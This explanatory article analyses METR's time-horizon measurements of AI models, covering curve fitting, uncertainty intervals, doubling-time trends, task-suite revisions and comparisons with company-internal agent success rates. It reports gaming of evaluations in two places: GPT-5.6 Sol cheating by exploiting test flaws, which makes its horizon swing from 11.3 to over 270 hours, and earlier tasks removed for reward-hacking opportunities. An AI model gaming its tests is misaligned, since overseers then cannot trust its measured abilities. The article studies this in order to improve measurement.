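Occasional failures on easy tasks also distort the curve by flattening it. METR showed this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. But its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because the steeper curve that fitted the easy tasks also fell faster on the long ones.

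METR also found a mistake in its fitting method. An extra term had penalised large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. METR removed the term in March 2026, after publishing the first Opus 4.5 figures, so the model's original 80% horizon of 27 minutes was probably a little low.

### The interval and the trend

To calculate the 95% interval, METR bootstraps at three levels, sampling task families first, then tasks within those families, then individual runs of those tasks. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 bootstrap samples. Sampling families first matters because a model good at one crossword task is probably good at the others, and treating the tasks as unrelated would make the interval too narrow.

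The interval treats each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widens it by 14%.

METR doubted the upper end of Opus 4.5's first interval and attributed it to a shortage of long tasks. In its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR said that a true horizon above 20 hours would be surprising given its other experience with the model.

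To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log h = a + b × date

The slope b is the growth per day, and log 2 ÷ b is the doubling time in days. A straight line on this scale means horizons double at regular intervals.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this slope than in any single horizon. Unusually easy tasks in a suite raise the results for all models, which moves the line up without making it much steeper. The slope is less reliable when errors affect mainly the long tasks, because long tasks have little influence on the horizons of older models.

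### Why 50%, and why not 80%

The 50% time horizon is h, one of the two numbers that METR fits. A model passes some tasks near that length and fails others, so these tasks provide plenty of information for the calculation, and a few broken tasks have little effect. At very high success rates, almost all the information comes from rare failures, and some of those will be caused by flaws in the task rather than by the model.

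METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than TH1.1 contains in total. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If an error in the scoring program made 2% of tasks impossible, a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

The case for using an 80% success rate is that it is closer to what people want from a tool. A 50% success rate can be useful when checking the answer is easy and failure does little harm, since the user can try again. However, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more attempts could raise its success rate there to about two-thirds at most. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, three attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time.

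Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. The choice of success rate can also change which model is ahead. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was well above the 173 minutes METR measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its 80% horizon was shorter, at 27 minutes compared with 32. The two models' fitted curves cross at tasks of about 50 minutes.

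The 80% horizon is calculated from the same h and β as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent measurement. A model that improves on very hard tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at anything. The 80% horizon is also more sensitive to the shape of the curve. When METR fitted other reasonable curves for recent models, 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

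The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the emphasis on 50% success. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responds to alarm in May 2026 over METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had reached the limits of the suite. He calls 50% an arbitrary and low bar that doesn't address reliability, which he considers the central weakness of generative AI. He also points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%, and that the suite would still have plenty of room to test models if METR required 80%.

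METR's best reply is that it also publishes 80% horizons, which doubled every 213 days in the original study, compared with 212 days for 50% horizons. The models were therefore becoming more reliable on tasks of any given length as well as completing longer ones. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

That reply addresses only part of the objection. Both trends come from the same two-parameter curves, so they support each other less than two separate measurements would. METR's expectation about 95% or 99% is also an extrapolation, as Marcus says. He is right that an employer can't use a 50% horizon to decide which work to hand over, and METR agrees. But a measure too lenient for that purpose can still show how fast models are improving.

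Another proposal is to drop fixed success rates and compare models with people directly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human workers. This avoids holding models to a standard that people don't meet, since nearly half the human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. But if many of those failures had little to do with how hard the tasks were, as METR says, they make people look less capable than they are and models look better by comparison.

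### How TH1.1 and TH2 changed the suite

Models soon began to exceed the range that TH1 could measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks with the most influence on the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less.

METR had released TH1.1 the month before. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or opportunities for reward hacking. METR also increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

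The extra tasks narrowed the intervals. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, while the upper end of its interval fell from about 21 hours to 12. Other models' horizons changed much more, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 falling by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Horizons measured on TH1 and TH1.1 are therefore not strictly comparable.

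METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes after the switch, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of this change is chance variation between runs, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with Vivaria. METR attributes most of the difference between TH1 and TH1.1 to the change in tasks and to chance.

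Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the next version, TH2, in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the original suite. METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, rather than a program, scored the designs.

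Estimated completion times are hard to avoid for very long tasks. A month of work is about 167 hours, so the 2,529 hours that people spent on the original suite would cover only 15 attempts at month-long tasks, and some of those would fail. If METR's estimates for such tasks are as accurate as its earlier ones, a task listed at 160 hours would probably take between 40 and 640 hours. The estimates for long tasks could easily be less accurate, because METR could check the earlier ones only on tasks that someone had finished.

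Random errors of this kind partly cancel out across many tasks, but a consistent error would not. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack measured times, so if researchers consistently overestimate or underestimate how long those tasks take, METR could misjudge how much progress has accelerated. Overestimates would lengthen the horizons of the newest models and leave those of older models almost unchanged, making progress look faster than it is.

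## What the time-horizon series shows and how firm it is

METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), an increase of about 180-fold in just under three years. METR's figures for later models are much less certain because those models could do most of the tasks METR had.

### Horizons since GPT-4

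Horizons measured on TH1 and TH1.1 are not strictly comparable, so the table gives the suite for each value. The rounded values for GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 come from Lee's April 2026 list of METR's estimates.

| Model | Date | Suite | 50% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | TH1.1 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
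| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1 | 4 hours 49 minutes (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1 | 5 hours 20 minutes (upper end about 12 hours) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | TH1.1 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1 | about 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | TH1.1 | at least 16 hours |
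| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | TH1.1 | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating |

A change of task suite can move a model's horizon by more than the gap between rival models. METR's first test of GPT-5 on TH1 gave it a horizon 27 minutes longer than that of the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4, according to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). On TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon is about 3 hours, roughly 43 minutes longer than on TH1. In March 2026, METR also corrected its fitting method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The TH1.1 figure for Opus 4.5 in the table predates that correction.

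The series has gaps, too. METR has limited capacity, so it publishes some measurements long after a model's release and skips some models entirely.

In November 2026, METR added TH2, the suite with much longer tasks. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review report, reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

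### Doubling times

If horizons double every D months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year. For example, doubling every 12 months is twofold annual growth, and doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold. Forecasts are therefore very sensitive to small differences in doubling time.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
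| Greenblatt, TH1 | 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, TH1 | January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The two middle estimates come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was far shorter. He concluded that progress that year was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

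METR (2026) published the last two estimates when it introduced TH1.1. They differ mainly because they start in different years. The estimate that starts in 2024 better detects a recent acceleration, but it uses fewer models, so one unusual result affects it more. METR cautioned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It had not retested models from before 2023 on TH1.1, so it could not compare the two suites' growth rates over the whole period.

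The faster estimates fit later results better than the original one did. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out the next month, and she described her reaction in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, though she did not take the 12 hours literally.

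### When models outgrow the suite

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. METR warned in February 2026 that models could do almost all of the tasks even in TH1.1. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

Once a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon lies beyond the data and depends on how METR extends the curve. Suppose that a model attempts ten tasks of 20 hours each, and that its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Opus 4.5's did. The number of passes then implies these horizons:

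| Passes out of ten | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20 hours |
| 6 | 40 hours |
| 7 | 85 hours |
| 8 | 214 hours |

One more pass roughly doubles the horizon. The actual calculation is steadier than this example because it uses results from the whole suite, but the same problem explains why Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Some of METR's random resamples leave out several of the long tasks that the model failed, and the curve can then reach 50% at a very long task length. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying that they "really mean it" when they call the measurement "extremely noisy."

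The lower end of the interval is firmer, because Opus 4.6 had plenty of successes on tasks lasting a few hours.

METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and considers any measurement above that length unreliable on TH1.1. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes excited social media posts that treated the result as a sign of AI "taking off". The lower bound can't support a claim about acceleration, because it is consistent with horizons of both 16 and 60 hours, which would imply very different growth rates since Opus 4.6.

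The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, but Marcus pointed out that it had exceeded the task suite's range only at the 50% level. Mythos had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and TH1.1 has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. But METR calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and would prefer to calculate it from a more flexible curve, which could fit the results on easy and hard tasks separately. METR kept the simpler curve partly so that readers could understand the method.

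Other analysts have estimated the horizons of newer models indirectly. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with each 5-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This method can be used despite the shortage of long tasks, but it assumes that the earlier relationship between index scores and horizons still holds for models that METR could not measure. If a model's index score is 5 points too high for its ability on long software tasks, its estimated horizon will be twice as long as it should be.

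### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. Different scoring choices gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

When a model cheats on a run, the evaluator has three obvious options. Counting the run as a failure gives the shortest horizon, counting it as a pass gives the longest, and leaving it out gives one in between.

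Counting cheating as failure is closest to METR's normal practice, since the model did not do the work. But a model that finds a shortcut may also have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case its measured horizon understates what it can do. Counting cheating as success has a worse flaw, because finding a bug in a scoring program may be much easier than eight hours of programming. Excluding runs with cheating changes the mix of tasks. If the model cheats mostly when stuck, the remaining runs will be the ones it found easier, and its measured horizon will be too long.

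The largest of the three figures is 24 times the smallest, but the success rates behind them may have been much closer together. On a curve that slopes like Opus 4.5's, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would pass half of 11.3-hour tasks, one with a horizon of 71 hours would pass about 75% of them, and one with a horizon of 270 hours about 86%. The two longer figures also far exceed the longest task in the suite, so METR could not check them against tasks of those lengths.

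Better scoring programs would prevent some cheating, and tasks longer than 30 hours would reduce the influence of the remaining cases. TH2 supplies longer tasks, but many of them are more open-ended, which can make them harder to score automatically.

### How much the levels could move

Even before Mythos, a small number of tasks had a large effect on the leading models' horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* criticised the test for covering only 14 samples and referred readers to Shashwat Goel's analysis of its weaknesses. The objection is sound for the long tasks. The whole TH1 suite had 170 tasks, so 14 can't be the total, but most of them were too short to reveal much about a model with a horizon of several hours.

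METR recalculated models' time horizons without the tasks whose instructions and solutions are public, about 15% of the suite. For most models, this changed the result by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the fall came from the five RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. METR thinks the newer model's scores were probably genuine, and not the result of having seen the solutions in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks that involve optimising a program. METR also thinks the scores show how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

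METR also tried to correct for errors in its task lengths. Its simplest method was to treat every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which reduced recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. In the second method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), METR added random errors to the task lengths, recalculated the horizon, and repeated this with larger and larger errors. It then extended the resulting trend backwards to estimate what the horizon would be if the task lengths contained no errors.

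| Method, for Opus 4.6 | Corrected horizon, all tasks | Corrected horizon, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 7 hours 38 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Curve that allows for occasional failures on easy tasks | 7 hours 4 minutes | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| Same slope for every model | 7 hours 51 minutes | 5 hours 36 minutes |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from studies of survival times | 6 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 13 minutes |

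The methods gave quite different horizons before the correction but agree closely after it, which is some reason to think that 12 hours was too high. The correction is very uncertain, though. When METR added about as much error as it believed the data already contained, the horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled. METR could not rule out that the right correction was zero or as large as 60%.

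METR also compared the curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting a model's results on it from the rest. Predictions were best when every model had the same slope. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information. A shared slope would also prevent failures on a few easy tasks from lengthening one model's horizon.

All the corrected values for Opus 4.6 are within its original interval of 5 to 66 hours but near the bottom, so a reader who knows only the interval would probably expect a longer horizon than METR's checks support. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method. It estimates that the task mix often changes the measured horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction.

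### Why growth rates are firmer than levels

ErnestScribbler found in November 2026 that errors in the human completion times can shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 while changing the doubling time by less than 10%.

The difference follows from how the doubling time is calculated. For two models released T months apart, with horizons h₁ and h₂, it is:

D = T ÷ log₂(h₂ ÷ h₁)

An error that multiplies both horizons by the same factor doesn't change the ratio h₂ ÷ h₁, so it doesn't change the doubling time D. An error changes D only if it affects some models proportionally more than others.

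Even an error that affects only the newest model has a limited effect on the doubling time estimated over a long period. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 came out 35 months apart, and the rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours is about 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. With the standard curve, METR gets 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 when it uses only private tasks and corrects for errors in their lengths. That is less than half the published figure, but if it were the true horizon, there would still be 6.3 doublings, or one every 5.5 months.

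The same correction makes a much larger difference over a short period. GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are only six months apart. A rise from 3 hours to 12 hours in that time gives a doubling time of three months, while a rise to 5 hours 20 minutes gives about seven months, the same as the original trend. The long-run growth rate is therefore much better established than the recent acceleration, which depends heavily on the models that METR can measure least well. Lee likewise concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

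Several known errors affect the newest models most. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made strong models' horizons too long and weak models' too short, so it exaggerated growth. Errors in task lengths made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but probably lengthened those of the strongest models after it.

One possible error, which ErnestScribbler could not test for, would have the opposite effect. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled workers, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. METR's horizons for the newest models would then be too short, and growth would be faster than it appears. If the long tasks should be listed at twice their current length, the horizon doubled 8.5 times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or once every 4.1 months.

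The proposal to compare models directly with people shows a similar pattern. It puts the horizon where the model's success curve crosses the human one, so when the two curves are nearly parallel, a slight change in either can move the horizon enormously. The horizon in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is more than 800,000 years. In the discussion of that piece, a defender of the approach accepts that its horizons are very sensitive to the human data. But a stronger human baseline moved the projected date at which models reach human level only from early 2026 to late 2026. The defender also argues that trends at a fixed success rate probably understate progress, because people become less reliable as tasks get longer.

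### What the trend can't show about the future

Future growth could differ from the past rate, even if that rate is well measured. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the TH1.1 results with a Bayesian model. Unlike METR's method, this Bayesian model estimates task difficulty, the AI models' ability and the trend together, so uncertainty about one carries over to the others.

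The reanalysis tried four reasonable shapes for the trend. All four fitted the data about equally well, with close scores for predicting held-out results and probabilities that matched the actual success rates almost equally well. The trends were similar for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. The reanalysis also found METR's 80% horizons to be off by about a factor of ten, far more than the factor of two that METR found when it tried other curves.

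A simple calculation shows how quickly similar trends can separate. Take a model with a horizon of 16 hours and three possible continuations:

| Continuation | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slows to one doubling every 7 months | 52 hours | 170 hours |
| Horizons keep doubling every 4 months | 128 hours | 1,020 hours |
| The first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time | 170 hours | 6,600 hours |

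After two years, the horizon is about one month of full-time human work in the first case, six months in the second and more than three years in the third. After four months, the second and third cases are identical, and the first is about a quarter lower. With intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, METR could not tell the three cases apart at that point.

More tasks would help measure models' current time horizons, but they can't show how the trend will continue. That depends on causes outside the data, such as how fast companies can add computing power and whether AI models speed up the research that improves them. For planning, METR's series is more useful as a range of growth rates than as a forecast of the time horizon on a particular date.

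### Other domains and cyberattacks

Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the trend might apply only to programming. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons from existing tests in other domains, including school and competition mathematics, science questions, video, computer use and self-driving cars. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly one to several hours, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly.

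These comparisons are rougher than METR's main series because the tests were not designed for this purpose and many had no measured human times for individual questions. Still, a fast doubling time in several domains makes it less likely that METR's original result came from an odd choice of software tasks. The domains are not fully independent evidence, because developers train models heavily on problems with answers that a program can check, and most of these tests consist of such problems. The large gap in computer use also means that a single number can't describe the length of tasks AI can do.

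Marcus cites a graph by Naam in which Claude Mythos Preview was not far off the earlier trend of the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. If the graph is right, there is reason for some caution about the latest software results, because part of the jump that alarmed observers in May 2026 may have been specific to software, or to the few long tasks in METR's suite.

The UK AI Security Institute keeps a separate series for cyberattacks, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In December 2025, it reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, newer models had exceeded that trend. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon on software tasks.

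A second organisation, using different tasks, has also found rapid growth, which METR's choice of tasks can't explain. But both series rely on tasks that a program can score, and in either series the hardest tasks can become too easy to measure further progress. Practice targets with no defenders are also easier to attack than networks whose staff watch for intruders, so a model with a given cyber horizon can't necessarily carry out a real attack of that length.

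## How far time horizons carry over to real work

METR's software tasks leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult, so a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite may have a much shorter horizon on a company's own projects. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. The success rates are far lower than one would expect from METR's horizons.

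### Differences between the suite and ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in his critique of METR's graph.

| METR's suite | Ordinary work |
|---|---|
| A program scores every result, so the goal has to be precise | Colleagues may disagree about whether a piece of work is good |
| No other AI agents take part | Workers cooperate and compete with others |
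| Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource | Most projects have a budget |
| Few tasks punish a single mistake | One bad command can delete customers' data |
| Little changes unless the model changes it | Colleagues edit the same code in the meantime |

Lee adds that people at work are sometimes unsure which task needs doing, and that their goals can change partway through a project.

Automatic scoring also favours models because developers can turn any task that a program can grade into a training exercise, and models practise a great deal on such exercises. METR says that to write gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance, it would essentially have to make more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard.

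METR's tasks are all self-contained, and none involves a conversation with a person. This matters more as tasks get longer, because most projects that last months require collaboration. METR therefore can't say whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with normal feedback from a manager. Marcus makes a related point about software engineers. They may oversee projects for months or years, so tasks that last a day or two test only part of their job.

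Task length may not predict success in every kind of work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test uses freelance programming jobs with real prices, and a job's price should be a reasonable guide to how long it takes. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and models' success rates, and one of the main authors on METR's time-horizon paper says he can't explain the result.

A time horizon can understate what models can do on unusually well-specified projects. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. A model can therefore have a much longer horizon on precisely described work than on vague requests.

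### METR's checks on realism

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of realism by listing 16 "messiness factors", features that are common in difficult real-world work but rare in their task suite. They scored every task that takes people at least a minute for messiness. None of the models in the 2025 study passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result, since METR considers the messier tasks more realistic.

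A success rate of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks were. The best model in that study had a horizon of about an hour, so it would have failed most tasks lasting several hours, even tidy ones. Kwa and colleagues also found that models improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. Messiness therefore seems to lower performance without slowing its growth. The evidence is limited, though, because a program scored even the messy tasks, which made them tidier than much office work.

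On tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that METR lists as ten hours would take someone who knew the code about half an hour to two hours. An employer comparing a model with its own experienced staff should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than METR reports.

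Witkin thinks the way METR paid people may have made the human times too long. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses based on the average time everyone spent on the task. Each person who succeeded got half their hourly rate for that average time, and the fastest of them got another full hourly rate for it. If the average were four hours and the rate were $100, someone who finished first in three hours would earn $900, and someone who succeeded in five hours would earn $700. People who expected to be the fastest had good reason to hurry, but the others could earn more from a task by taking longer.

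Memorised answers are another possible source of error, because they would not help a model with new work. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. When METR later recalculated the horizons without the tasks it had published, most models' horizons fell by only 5% to 10%, which suggests that memorisation was not a major cause of the overall trend.

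In August 2025, METR checked whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. It gave 18 tasks from its first developer trial to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to add to the project. Common faults included missing tests, poor documentation and code that was hard to maintain. METR estimated that fixing the code that passed would take about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. The model had saved some work, but less than a pass-or-fail score would suggest.

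### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table adds figures from two articles about the same report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others.

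| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models for users | 25% |

The rates are lowest for building and programming, which resemble METR's tasks more than monitoring or communication does. The gap between METR's results and OpenAI's therefore can't simply be due to models being better at programming than at other work. The high rate for monitoring may also be weak evidence about long tasks, because an agent that watches a training run for four hours might make many brief checks, which METR would count as short tasks done repeatedly.

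The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains how the company produced its earlier estimates. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need. During the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

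In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that Google released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model. He calculates that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show how quickly the agents are improving.

Agents can be very useful even if they often fail when left alone. In an internal OpenAI poll described in Infobae's article on the November report, all but one of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of the agents' value, but these are consistent with how people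 use agents. A researcher can run several at once, correct their mistakes and discard the failures.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's figures contradict influential forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. This estimate already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

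He compares these internal horizons with 80% horizons that he predicts from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which implies predicted horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours. He adds that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimated real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

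The size of this gap depends partly on the prediction. The nine-hour and six-hour horizons are extrapolations from index scores, not METR measurements. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, about four hours, is closer to a direct measurement. It is 15 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 27 times as long as Google's. Those comparisons are between different companies' models, and Mythos is older than the models OpenAI was using in October, so the gap for OpenAI's newest models is probably more than 15-fold.

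Part of the gap could come from which people the models are compared with. METR's task lengths are for skilled people who don't know the project, and Naam cites an estimate that specialists can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are for their own experienced researchers, a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to 3.3 and 4.1 times. An 18-fold correction, the largest difference METR found between contractors and maintainers, would reduce them to about 2. But in its September report, OpenAI describes its figures only as the time a human would take. If the estimates assume a newcomer to the code, the full gap remains.

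The two kinds of test also treat bad requests differently. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but a researcher at OpenAI may ask for something impossible or omit an important constraint, and a skilled person might fail at that request too. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but nobody knows how often people would have succeeded at the same requests. In METR's human tests, people failed in nearly half their attempts at longer tasks.

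Staff also choose which tasks to give to agents, and they probably avoid work they expect an agent to ruin. Success rates across all of OpenAI's research tasks would then be lower than the reported rates, and the real gap would be larger than Naam's estimate. The evidence supports his claim that METR-style horizons greatly overstate how long a task agents can reliably complete inside a company, but it doesn't support a precise figure of 33 or 41.

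As Naam acknowledges, METR had warned against reading its horizons this way, and so had the *AI 2027* team. METR points out that doubling the horizon would not double the amount of work a company could automate. A stronger model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each one will take a person longer to fix.

### Level and growth

If horizons grow exponentially, a large gap in level may not last long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, internal horizons would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam accepts this reasoning but argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far less between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

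A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates shows that the answer depends on the chosen level of success. Each month's two rates determine METR's two-parameter curve if every task is assigned the geometric midpoint of its range as its length (about 2 hours 50 minutes for one range and 5 hours 40 minutes for the other). The table also shows the results if 10% of the requests in each month were impossible.

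| Measure | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, reported rates | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% horizon, reported rates | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |
| 50% horizon, 10% of requests impossible | 1 hour | 3 hours | about 4 months |
| 80% horizon, 10% of requests impossible | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | about 9 months |

At 50% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew about as fast as horizons on METR's suite. At 80%, it barely grew, which agrees with Naam. But the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in this calculation, so they depend heavily on the slope of the curve. A modest share of impossible requests would halve the 80% doubling time, because better models can't eliminate those failures. The 16 minutes in the table matches Naam's figure partly by coincidence, since he used more of OpenAI's data and adjusted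 the result.

Growth is even harder to judge when the tasks that staff delegate change, as OpenAI warned. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 70% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate, so the overall rate is 40%. A better model raises the two rates to 80% and 20%, but staff give it harder work in response, and only a quarter of its tasks are now easy. The overall rate falls to 35%, even though the model has improved at both kinds of task.

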